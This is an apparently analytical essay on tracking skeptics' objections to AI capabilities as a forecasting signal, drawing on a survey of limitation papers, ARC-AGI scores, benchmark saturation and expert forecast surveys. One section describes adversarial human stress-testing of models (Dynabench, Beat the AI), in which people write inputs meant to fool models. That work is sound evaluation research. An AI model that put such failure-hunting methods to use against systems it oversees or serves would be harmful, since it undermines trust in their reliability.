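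They reduced this collection in two steps. First they kept the 64,110 papers whose title or abstract contained at least one of 90 keywords, such as "prompt injection" or "commonsense reasoning". Then they had Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, rate each abstract from 0, for no mention of language models, to 5, for a paper entirely about their limitations. The 14,648 papers rated 3 or higher made up the final set. (The survey's tables give this total, although one paragraph has subtotals that add up to only 11,120.)

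Unlike Goldblatt, they checked the model against people. Two professors and two students rated 445 abstracts by hand, though one of the students rated 195 of them alone. To measure agreement the team used Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters give the same rating to 70% of papers, and would do so for 30% by chance, kappa is 0.4/0.7, or 0.57. The human raters in the study started at 0.27 and reached 0.57 after three rounds of discussing their rules. A weighted version of kappa penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, so a 2 against a 5 counts nine times as much as a 2 against a 3. On the weighted version, the human raters scored 0.75 with one another and Llama scored 0.74 against their final ratings, so Llama agreed with them about as well as they agreed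 with each other.

Llama tended to rate papers too high. Only papers rated 3 or higher count, and 24,721 papers received a 2, so even a slight bias could change the total by more than a thousand. But the share of language-model papers that focus on limitations rose from about a tenth in early 2022 to about a third by 2025, which is too large an increase for this bias to explain.

Kostikova and colleagues sorted the complaints in the papers into topics by two methods, one that gave each paper a single topic and one that allowed several. Reasoning was the most common topic in the conference papers under both methods, at 36% of papers with the single-topic method and 26% with the multiple-topic method. In the arXiv papers, it ranked third with the single-topic method, behind social bias and security, and second with the multiple-topic method, behind trustworthiness.

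The topics of limitation papers on arXiv also changed. By the second method, the share on security risks rose from about 9% to 11%, and the share on combining text with images or sound rose from about 2% to nearly 10%. The share on alignment, meaning how well models follow human values and safety rules, grew to about 18%. Papers on generalization, which covers failures on unfamiliar kinds of input, fell from about 35% to 20%, and papers on bias fell from nearly 25% to 13%.

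The mix of complaints at the conferences stayed much the same. Only complaints about long documents rose statistically significantly, and barely (p = 0.049). With 13 topics and the usual 5% threshold, there is a roughly even chance that at least one would pass by luck. The single-topic method found no such rise, so the rise may not be real. The six significant changes among the 15 arXiv topics are much harder to explain by chance.

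These counts measure how much attention a limitation gets, and Kostikova and colleagues warn against reading them as a measure of how severe it is. For example, reasoning's share of the arXiv limitation papers showed no clear trend over the whole period, even though models went from failing almost every Blocksworld puzzle to solving nearly all the small ones in those years.

New topics may grow because models have improved. People can complain that a model loses track of a 200-page report only once models accept documents that long. Kostikova and colleagues think the rise in papers on images and sound probably reflects the vision models that appeared in mid-2023. If so, a new kind of complaint would show that models had recently begun to attempt a task.

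The survey can't show whether objections narrowed, because its ratings measure how much of an abstract concerns limitations, not how strong the claim is. "Models cannot plan" and "models sometimes plan badly" could both receive a 4. But Llama also extracted the sentences in which each abstract states the limitation, and the team has released its annotated abstracts. Someone could sort those sentences into "cannot" and "sometimes fails" by topic and quarter, then check whether the balance shifted before or after benchmark scores rose. This would be the largest test of narrowing so far, and it would use objections that nobody had selected based on how they turned out.

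### What the public complains about

Newspapers provide a longer record. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) studied 30 years of New York Times coverage. Discussion of AI was more often optimistic than pessimistic throughout the period, and it increased sharply after 2009. But worries about loss of control, ethics and jobs had grown in the years before the study, along with hopes for AI in healthcare and education.

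*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites a study that compared newspaper headlines from before and after the launch of ChatGPT and found more coverage and more negative sentiment after it. Negative coverage grew as models became more capable. That makes sense if much of it concerned what AI might do to people, since someone who fears losing a job to a machine assumes the machine can do the work. Treating the volume of complaints as a sign that AI was failing would have led to the wrong conclusion.

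Complaints by users come closer to the objections that forecasters need, and the Hacker News thread about Goldblatt's dataset contains several from March 2026. One reader asked why language models "still can't actually count", but in the same comment praised Claude for making a tedious piece of office software halfway bearable. Another proposed a measurable standard, writing that a model is useful if, more than 90% of the time, getting it to do a job costs less than doing the job oneself.

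A third exchange in the frontpage copy of the thread shows how unstable such wording can be. A commenter called albatross79 argued that a system that couldn't reliably count the letters in a word wasn't AI. Someone replied that models process text in chunks of several letters rather than letter by letter, and that current models would simply write a program to count them. Seventeen minutes after the first comment, albatross79 offered a much broader standard, that AI should give correct output in a wide variety of situations, including ones beyond human experience. The change was prompted by the reply, since no new model had come out in between.

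A handful of comments on one forum can't represent the public, and people who argue about Marcus online are probably more opinionated than most. But bulk counts of social media posts would draw largely on exchanges like this one. A change in wording within a single argument should count as noise, so a tracker would do better to compare what the same person says months apart.

### Asking how much instead of whether

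Part of the difficulty is that questions such as "can language models reason?" allow only a yes or a no. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues instead ask how much reasoning a model can do. They set up 18 scales for abilities, kinds of knowledge and other sources of difficulty, and rate how demanding every test question is on each one. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. METR's time horizon works in much the same way, with task length as its only scale.

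A simple formula shows how this changes an argument. Suppose the chance of success depends on the gap between a model's ability, a, and a question's demand, d:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(a − d)))

A model with an ability of 3 would correctly answer 88% of questions at level 2, half of those at level 3 and 12% of those at level 4. A critic tests it at level 4 and reports that it can't reason, while an enthusiast tests it at level 2 and reports that it can. Both describe the model correctly. If its successor has an ability of 4, it will correctly answer half of the same level 4 questions, and the critic's objection will narrow from "cannot" to "unreliable".

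Forecasters could also use the scales to measure narrowing, by rating how demanding each example that critics publish is, from GPT-2's plates and cookies to the Olympiad problems of 2025. If the ratings rose steadily, forecasters could estimate when the examples would become as demanding as a task of practical interest. But a critic looking for something funny will pick easy questions that a model happens to miss, and those are weak evidence of the level at which it usually fails. Some objections, such as that agents can't run a project for a month, also concern work that is hard to break into questions.

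### A tracker for objections

A dataset built to test narrowing would have to begin with the choice of critics. The organisers could follow Luu's rule for futurists and take the names from a list that somebody else had drawn up, then collect everything those people wrote about AI capabilities in a fixed period. They would group repeated statements of one objection into a single entry with several dated quotations, so that repetition did not inflate the count and changes of wording were easy to see.

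Each entry would need these fields:

- The exact quotation, with enough context to show what it meant.
- The date on which the person said or wrote it.
- The model the person tested, or a note that there was none.
- The strength of the claim: that machines will never do the task, that current ones can't, that they do it unreliably, or that doing it means little.
- The overturning test, a task and a success rate that would prove the objection wrong, and whether the critic or the organisers supplied it.
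- The outcome.

Different people should fill in the last two parts of the record. The coders who judge strength would see the quotation without its author, date or any model names, since a mention of GPT-3 gives away the year. Otherwise a coder who knows that models later mastered the task may read an ambiguous sentence as a concession. The judges of the outcome would see only the overturning test, not whether the objection had narrowed. They would run every test on the best available models at fixed intervals, perhaps once a quarter, so that the recorded date of success didn't depend on when someone happened to run the test.

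The less coders agree, the larger the dataset must be. Suppose narrowed objections fall within a year 20 percentage points more often than the others. If coders misclassify a fifth of each group, the measured difference shrinks to 12 points, and the number of objections needed to detect it grows from just under 50 in each group to about 130. A few rounds of practice, like those that raised agreement in the survey of papers, would therefore greatly reduce the number of objections to collect.

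The outcomes need plain categories too. *Everything Daniel Has Said About AI Since 2016, Graded by His AI* uses a language model to grade the predictions of the security writer Daniel Miessler. The first version had ten grades. Readers noticed that seven of them were "flavors of being right", and the next version had five, with no credit for predictions that are still open. For objections, four categories should be enough: overturned, still standing, not yet tested, and too vague to test. The published count should include the vague objections, because a critic who makes mostly vague ones is of little use to a forecaster, even if the rest all prove correct.

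The letter-counting complaint and Zitron's remark about video show how the coding would work.

| Field | Counting letters | AI video |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | "if it can't count the letters in a word reliably it's not AI" | "AI video won't get truly fixed just by waiting a year" |
| Speaker | albatross79 | Ed Zitron |
| Date | March 2026 | 2024 |
| Model tested | None named | None named |
| Strength | Does it unreliably | Current models can't |
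| Overturning test | 300 random words, all correct (set by the organisers) | None, until someone defines "fixed" |
| Outcome | Not yet tested | Too vague to test |

The organisers can test the first entry once they define "reliably". Requiring 300 correct answers in a row is one reasonable choice, because people fail trivial tasks roughly 1% of the time, and a model that failed that often would pass only about one time in 20. The organisers should run the test both with and without letting the model write code, since the commenters disagreed about whether using a program should count. A model that passed both versions would refute the objection about counting, but albatross79 might still deny that the model was AI, and there is no test for that part of the entry.

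Coders must not mark the second entry overturned just because they know that AI video has improved a great deal since 2024 and that, as Luu reports, people now use it for a lot of low-budget work. In one interview that Luu describes, Zitron defended his view by saying that nobody would make a movie with AI video. That objection is clearer than the first and should have its own entry, with a test that Zitron could help to set, such as whether a cinema chain shows a feature film whose pictures all came from a model.

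## Comparison with benchmark saturation

Building such a tracker would take a lot of work, and benchmarks already provide dated scores on fixed tasks. The work is worth doing only if forecasters can learn something from objections that they can't learn from scores, or can learn it sooner.

Benchmarks used to last much longer than they do now. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) reports that machines took about 15 years to come close to human accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and about seven to pass it on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs. GLUE, a collection of language tests, lasted about a year. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) notes that when GLUE was introduced in 2018, its creators thought solving it was "beyond the capability of current transfer learning methods". That objection covered only the methods of the day, and a new model,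 BERT, soon did much better on the tests.

Kiela and colleagues plot this history with each benchmark's first score at −1 and human performance at 0. The chart shows the time to human level shrinking, but not how much models had to improve to get there. A test on which models first scored 40% and one on which they first scored 80% both start at −1. Models may have reached human level quickly on some of the newer tests partly because they were already good when the tests came out.

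Matching people is also different from saturation, since a test can still separate models that all beat the average person. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define saturation by the gap between the best model and the fifth best. They divide the gap by its standard error, the amount of chance variation they expect in it, to get a ratio R. Then they calculate

saturation index = e^(−R²)

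An index near 1 means the top five models are practically tied. On a test of 10,000 questions where the best model scores 92% and the fifth scores 90%, the index is 0.78, which counts as high. If the fifth scored 85%, the index would be 0.09.

By this measure, 29 of 60 text benchmarks were highly saturated. The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Benchmarks with private test questions were no less saturated than the rest, but there were only four of them.

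The figure of 29 depends heavily on how the index counts questions. To stop very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions, so 10,000 questions count as 100. If all 10,000 counted, the index in the first example would fall from 0.78 to practically zero. When they counted every question in the real benchmarks, the ranking hardly changed, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore more reliable than the number classed as saturated.

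The effort needed to find a failure might still track progress once a benchmark saturates, and researchers have measured it.

### Paying people to find failures

Kiela's group built Dynabench, a website where people try to fool a model. A person writes a question, sees the model's answer at once, and tries again if the answer is right. Other people check that the model was really wrong. Developers then train a better model, often on the failures collected so far, and start another round.

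The project adopted three rounds of data from Nie and colleagues, who gave people a short passage and asked them to write a statement that was definitely true, definitely false or neither, and that the model would misjudge. In one passage, a goose ran onto a rugby pitch and the crowd chanted its name. The model failed to infer that the crowd must have thought they knew the goose's name.

| Round | Model | Apparent failures, share of attempts | Confirmed failures, share of attempts | Seconds per confirmed failure |
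|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 29.7% | 18.3% | 199 |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 16.6% | 8.1% | 355 |
| 3, all passages | RoBERTa, retrained | 17.5% | 8.6% | 284 |
| 3, Wikipedia only | RoBERTa, retrained | 14.8% | 6.9% | 337 |

The first two rounds used only Wikipedia passages, so the last row is the fairest comparison with them. Confirmed failures became steadily rarer, but the time needed to find one rose and then fell slightly. Pay went up each round, which may have made people work faster or try harder.

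Checkers confirmed 62% of the apparent failures in round 1 and only about half in the later rounds. As models improved, a larger share of their supposed mistakes came from doubtful questions or errors by the person asking. The same is probably true of complaints about AI on social media, which nobody checks.

In *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020), people wrote questions about a passage to try to fool three successively stronger models. They fooled the weakest 59% of the time, BERT 47% and RoBERTa 44%. On the ordinary version of the test, the share of answers that weren't exactly right fell much further, from 35% for the weakest model to 13% for RoBERTa. People took 552 seconds to complete a batch of up to five questions against the weakest model, 722 against BERT and 686 against RoBERTa.

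A forecaster who tracked only the fooling rate would have seen slower progress than one who tracked ordinary benchmark scores. But the fooling rate also showed that RoBERTa was far from reliable when its benchmark scores looked nearly perfect. In 2021 Kiela and colleagues reported confirmed error rates of 33% to 44% on four tasks, including judging whether a review was positive, a task some people considered solved.

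Changes in the fooling rate might reflect the skill of the people attacking the model. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) describes a control in which people attacked two models, one that researchers kept updating and one that stayed the same. The fooling rate fell for the updated model and stayed roughly level for the other. The updated model therefore did improve, though perhaps only narrowly, since the researchers used just ten passages.

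Results from different projects are much harder to compare. In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021), people needed about four minutes to fool a model that answered questions about pictures. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (2022), people working alone needed more than 25 minutes to fool a model that answered questions about written passages. The models, tasks and rules all differed, so the longer time doesn't show that models became harder to fool. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) adds that people may concentrate on a few weaknesses of the model they are testing and give rare cases too much weight. Critics who repeat a famous failure also give too much weight to a few weaknesses.

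### From an objection to a benchmark

Chollet complained that AI memorises instead of adapting, and in 2019 he turned that complaint into a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that changes one grid into the other, such as filling in every closed shape, and apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written steps. The best competition entry of 2024 reached 53.5%, and o3 scored 88% at the end of that year, at high cost.

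The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, announced ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025. The puzzles look similar but combine several rules, and people take about five minutes to solve each one instead of 30 seconds. The winner of that year's competition scored 24%. In December the start-up Poetiq used GPT-5.2 to score 75% on the public puzzles. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) described that score as well above human level. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later four teams passed 85% on the private puzzles, and the best reached 91.25%.

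ARC-AGI-3, announced on 25 March 2026, consists of small video games with no instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, has a few keys and sometimes a pointer, and must work out the rules and the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. A game qualified if at least two of ten people finished it on their first try, so the foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all.

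The score for each completed level depends on how many actions the model took compared with a fairly good human player:

level score = (human actions / model actions)²

Models get a little extra credit for beating the human, and later levels count for more. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human earns 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would earn 1%. The foundation stops a model at about five times the typical human count, and finishing a level at that limit would earn roughly 4%. The four models it tested at release scored between 0.1% and 0.5%, so they must have failed to finish nearly every level.

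These four scores also show a weakness of the saturation index. They are so close together that the index is about 0.98, although models had barely begun to solve the games. Akhtar and colleagues would call this stagnation, and they warn that a tie at a low score doesn't mean models have mastered the task.

### Two scores for the same model

The best models still scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in the spring. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% in July (The Algorithmic Bridge, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*). On 3 September, ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100% on the same two setups.

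In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. In the adapted setup, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and software compresses the record when it gets long. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the 99.9% to the setup, or harness. The setup clearly matters, since the same model scored 37 points higher with the adapted one.

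But the setup can't explain the whole rise. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes giving GPT-5.6 essentially the same help, which tripled its score. If the starting point was the official 7.8%, the tripled score was about 23%, far below what GPT-6 Astra scored five weeks later. OpenAI ran the GPT-5.6 test itself, so the two results may not be exactly comparable.

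The adapted setup also differs from software written for particular games. In the foundation's early tests, one such program raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. The adapted setup contained no strategies for playing the games, and GPT-6 Astra did well with it across 55 games that the public had not seen.

The standard score is also better than it sounds. A model would score 70% if it finished every level with about 19% more actions than the human baseline. It could also score 70% by playing most levels efficiently and failing the rest, and the total doesn't show which of these happened.

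### Critics' words beside the scores

The table sets these scores beside what critics, including the test's own designers, were saying at the time.

| Date | Version and score | What critics said | Which moved first |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Version 1: 88% | The solutions cost too much | The score |
| December 2025 | Version 2: 24% in the competition, 75% on public puzzles | General AI still needs new ideas, and version 3 will test interaction | The objection, by about five months |
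| March 2026 | Version 3: 0.5% at most | Highly efficient adaptation is "still well outside our reach" | Neither |
| July 2026 | Version 3: 7.8% | The score is "scandalous" | The score |
| September 2026 | Version 3: 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapted | The ability may not be robust or extend to open-ended work | The score |
| November 2026 | Version 3: 70.3% standard, 100% adapted | Users still report failures | The score |

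The exception is the move from puzzles to games in version 3. ARC Prize lists a post from 19 August 2025 about the first 30 days of a preview of version 3, so the designers had changed their test by July, months before any system did well on version 2. They may have foreseen that systems would do well on version 2, but they also wanted to test exploration and planning, which puzzles on a page can't test, and would probably have built the games anyway.

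What people said gave no similar warning of the jump in scores on version 3. In the spring, The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* covered the foundation's explanation of why models were still scoring below 1%. That summer, ARC Prize still described the games as hard for current AI. The writer who called 7.8% scandalous also found it impressive, which is perhaps the closest anyone came to narrowing an objection, but the writer was reacting to the new score.

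The scores themselves were a somewhat better warning. Treated as success rates, they imply that the odds of success rose about 17-fold between March and July, doubling roughly once a month. At that pace, the best model would have reached 63% on the standard setup in about November. GPT-6 Astra reached that score at the start of September. Anyone extrapolating in July would have had good reason to doubt a trend based on two points, but the forecast would have been off by only about two months.

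On the day of the September result, Marcus called the model impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) and said the key question was how robust its new ability was. He expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He also felt vindicated, because he had argued for years that AI needed symbolic models of the world, and the model kept track of the games by writing rules in a compact symbolic notation. The result could therefore count as a success for his theory without answering his practical objection.

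ARC Prize (2025) credits the first version of ARC-AGI with pinpointing the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, and the ARC Prize Foundation later wrote that no other benchmark had identified it so precisely. The later claim seems too strong, since Kambhampati's group had found a similar jump on disguised planning puzzles in September 2024. The ARC-AGI score rose when the new models appeared, so it gave no warning of them. The rise may have given about a year's warning of dependable coding agents, if Karpathy's date of December 2025 is right.

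### Training towards the test

A score can also rise because developers have prepared a model for the test. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened, on purpose or by accident, with the first two versions of ARC-AGI. Models receive the puzzles as numbers that each stand for a colour. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, its instructions did not mention ARC-AGI or the colours, yet the model correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its written reasoning.

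This is good evidence that Gemini 3 had seen ARC-AGI material in training, but it doesn't show how much this raised its score. The colour code is public, and knowing it doesn't solve any puzzles. The foundation worries more that a developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically, and train on the correct solutions. The private questions would then resemble the training puzzles even if nobody had leaked them. This might help explain why private questions didn't protect the benchmarks that Akhtar's group studied, though four cases are too few to say.

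The 2026 competition shows how much preparing for a specific test can raise scores. Faisal mentions a model trained from scratch with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that scored 36% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. The previous year's winner had scored 24%, though on the private puzzles. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes fitting an open model onto limited hardware and building software around it for these two tests. The resulting system scored 87% on ARC-AGI-2 and 76% on ARC-AGI-3, both on the public leaderboards. These are real engineering achievements, but the scores are weaker evidence of what AI can do elsewhere than the same scores from a general-purpose model would be.

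For version 3, the foundation released only 25 games, kept 110 hidden, and deliberately made the hidden games different from the public ones. Critics who invent a question on the spot get the same protection without extra effort, but they lose it when they publish the question.

Faulty tests can also hide progress. Akhtar and colleagues cite an example from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. OpenAI found that many of the tasks that models often failed had automatic checks that rejected correct solutions. Someone who saw scores level off on this benchmark might have thought the models had reached their limit.

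### Counting the same evidence twice

Critics design benchmarks and cite the scores, so an objection and a score are often the same piece of evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives models an even chance of mastering some kind of work within a year, then sees a new benchmark score and triples the odds, which raises the estimate to 75%. If a critic softens an objection because of that score and the forecaster triples the odds again, the estimate rises to 90% with no new evidence.

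Low scores need to be read with the same care. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on that year's competition, states that every version is meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". The first scores on a new version will therefore be low, as on the tests Bowman warned about. How long a version lasts before it is beaten is more informative. Version 1 lasted about five years. Version 2 lasted nine months if 75% on public puzzles counts as beating it, or 20 months if a competitor had to reach 85% on private ones. Version 3 lasted just over five months on its adapted score and is still unbeaten on its standard one.

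The foundation counts passes on earlier versions and treats them as important, so introducing harder versions isn't goalpost shifting. It openly describes the gap between AI and people as a moving target. The next version, planned for early 2027, will test what the foundation calls the "invention gap", the ability to create new ideas instead of applying known ones. Carlini had trouble defining a limit of this kind, and the foundation will have to define one well enough to score it.

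### Work without a fixed scale

Even Dynabench, the method closest to what critics do, began with tasks that have a clear right answer. For longer pieces of writing, Kiela and colleagues suggested asking a person whether the result was good enough. Critics can also object to work that has no clear right answer, long before anyone builds a test for it. For example, a lawyer can complain that a model's brief missed the point, or a manager that an agent lost track of a project in its third week.

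Such complaints can also show that an impressive score overstates what a model can do. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) put the perfect score and users' reports of failures in the same headline. OpenAI's coding agents, for example, still failed most complex tasks on some of the company's own software that year. Someone who looked only at the ARC-AGI-3 games would have expected the agents to do much better.

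But skeptics rarely rate how bad a failure is on a scale that would also apply to the next model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) shows how much this can matter. It examines the claim that AI is already generally intelligent because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many mental tasks, and tests it against several families of definitions using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on levels of capability, psychological testing or skill at learning did not, and economic definitions left it undecided for lack of evidence that AI was replacing workers. One person did all the scoring, but the disagreement is plausible because the definitions measure different things.

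The word "robust" has the same problem. The standard score rose from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 to 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra, but a forecaster can't tell whether Marcus's objection was any closer to being refuted.

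## Comparison with expert forecasts

Asking experts for probabilities avoids some of the ambiguity of words like "robust". Anyone can check a batch of probabilities against what happened, or ask the same experts the same questions a year later to see how far their views have moved. Skeptics' objections are useful to a forecaster only if they add information to the experts' answers.

### Surveys of AI researchers

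AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed machine-learning researchers about much the same list of tasks in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey. The team contacted 1,634 authors from two leading conferences, and 352 (21%) responded. Respondents estimated when a task would become feasible by giving three years, each paired with a probability. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and reported the year in which the average reached 50%.

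| Task | Years until an even chance | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 5.6 | Start of 2022 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 8.2 | August 2024 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 9.6 | Start of 2026 |
| Beat the best Go players after only as many games as they have played | 17.6 | Start of 2034 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 33.8 | Early 2050 |

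The Go forecast was about an AI winning with no more practice than a person gets, and it isn't due for another seven years. AlphaGo's win over the champion Lee Sedol, two months before the survey began, didn't meet that condition, because AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, compared with Lee's 50,000.

The Python forecast was probably about three years too late, since OpenAI's Codex model could write short Python functions from plain descriptions in 2021. But the question described a system that must write a sorting program from only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of sorting, so a model trained on thousands of sorting programs from the internet arguably doesn't qualify. The essay forecast was also too late, judging by the A that GPT-4 got on Caplan's university exam in March 2023. The Putnam forecast looks the least accurate, at more than 20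 years too late, because models that won Olympiad gold in 2025 and have since proved hundreds of new results are surely up to the Putnam's standard. The laundry forecast was too early, since researchers in 2023 were still predicting when robots would manage the task.

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, gave the survey's near-term forecasts a Brier score of 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. His score was 0.19 before he changed his mind about two of the tasks. A commenter who had tried the same exercise also thought the experts well calibrated, but reported that a member of AI Impacts considered the Python task unmet because models had not done it in the way the question specified. Even when experts give dated forecasts, then, people can disagree about whether a task was achieved.

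*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the much larger 2023 survey, which received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. The survey defined a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could, if it chose, do it in less than a year. A task should therefore become feasible before anyone does it, so if a model succeeds before the predicted date, the forecast was too late by more than the gap between the two dates.

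The surveyed experts also estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave this an even chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in 2022 and by 2047 in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two surveys, so the experts seem to have revised their forecasts after the models improved, much as skeptics revise their claims. Forecasts for the 32 narrower tasks moved an average of one year earlier between 2022 and 2023, although 11 of them moved later.

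The forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. In 2023, half the respondents gave the year by which the chance would reach a given level, and the other half gave the chance by a given year. The first group expected a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task in 17 years, and the second group in 34 years. Asking about all occupations instead of all tasks moved the date from 2047 to 2116. Both differences are larger than the 13-year shift between surveys taken a year apart, so a change in the answers to the same question is better evidence than the date itself.

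Forecasts can also change between surveys because different people answered. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that went back to people who had taken part in 2016, and several near-term forecasts had moved to earlier dates. Collections of objections can rarely be checked this way, because the critics and their wording both change.

### The 2022 tournament

Forecasters with good records also underestimated language models. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores on two tests by June 2022. They expected 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 57.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The actual scores were 50.3% and 67.5%. The forecasters had not expected MATH scores to reach about 50% until 2025.

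The next year, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 people, some specialists in the subjects covered and others superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. QuALITY, in the table below, tests understanding of long passages.

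| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Outcomes with a probability of about 10% should happen one time in ten, but all four of these happened. Anyone who underestimated how quickly language models would improve was likely to get all four wrong, though, so they amount to one or two mistakes. Across all 38 resolved questions, including those on climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate.

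The Olympiad forecast would have been poor even if critics had narrowed their objections first. In the invented table of 40 objections used earlier to explain base rates, narrowing was 1.5 times as common among objections that fell as among those that stood. Seeing critics narrow their objections would therefore multiply the odds by 1.5, raising the superforecasters' 2.3% to 3.4% and the experts' 8.6% to 12%. Raising 2.3% to an even chance would take evidence 42 times as likely to appear if AI was going to win gold as if it was not.

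Most people in the tournament failed to beat simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule. A signal from skeptics should therefore have to improve on a trend line, not just on one expert's opinion.

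### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) every month. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* includes a forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert expected a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

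In April and May 2026, the panel forecast METR's time horizons. The median expert expected the longest 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows from 3 hours 6 minutes to 3.4 hours in about two weeks.

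The same experts gave an eight-hour horizon an even chance of arriving by 2030, while superforecasters chose 2028 and members of the public chose 2037. Superforecasters had been more doubtful than the experts in 2022, but now they expected faster progress. The estimates from METR's chart that Naam compared with real work imply horizons of roughly six to nine hours already in 2026.

The panel also estimated when artificial general intelligence would arrive. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would arrive before 2100 and, assuming it did, a median date of 2050. But the question defines arrival as the point when more than half the panel agrees that such a system exists, so the forecasts also depend on when most experts will drop their objections. The AI effect could delay that even if the models met the written definition.

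### One milestone, two kinds of evidence

One of the tasks in the 2023 survey was solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI first did this in September 2026, when OpenAI released its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations.

| Date | Forecast, objection or result |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Marcus writes that 70% accuracy is no good for multiplication |
| October 2023 | Surveyed researchers put the even chance 27 years away, in 2050 |
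| Mid-2025 | An article on AI and mathematics sees "a huge difference" between school problems and research |
| July 2025 | Models win Olympiad gold |
| November 2025 | A LEAP report gives a 60% chance by 2040 |
| June 2026 | The best model solves six or seven of ten research questions |
| September 2026 | OpenAI releases the Navier–Stokes proof |

In 2023, both the objection and the survey would have led a forecaster to underestimate AI progress. Someone who read that models couldn't multiply reliably had no reason to expect a famous proof three years later, and the survey's estimate was 27 years. Unlike the objection, the survey provided a number that a forecaster could revise.

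The 60% is the median expert's forecast in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). If the chance were the same every year, it would be about 6% a year, and the cumulative chance would reach 50% around 2037, 13 years earlier than in the 2023 survey. Part of that shift may come from the question, because the panel's version also counted substantial help from AI. Even so, the forecast implied only about a 5% chance of success in the ten months before the proof.

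The critics moved from school problems to research in mid-2025 but gave no date. The panel's forecast was more useful, because a forecaster could start from its 6% a year and raise that estimate after each new result. The best guide was the June 2026 score, which showed that models could already do much of the work, but it came only three months before the proof.

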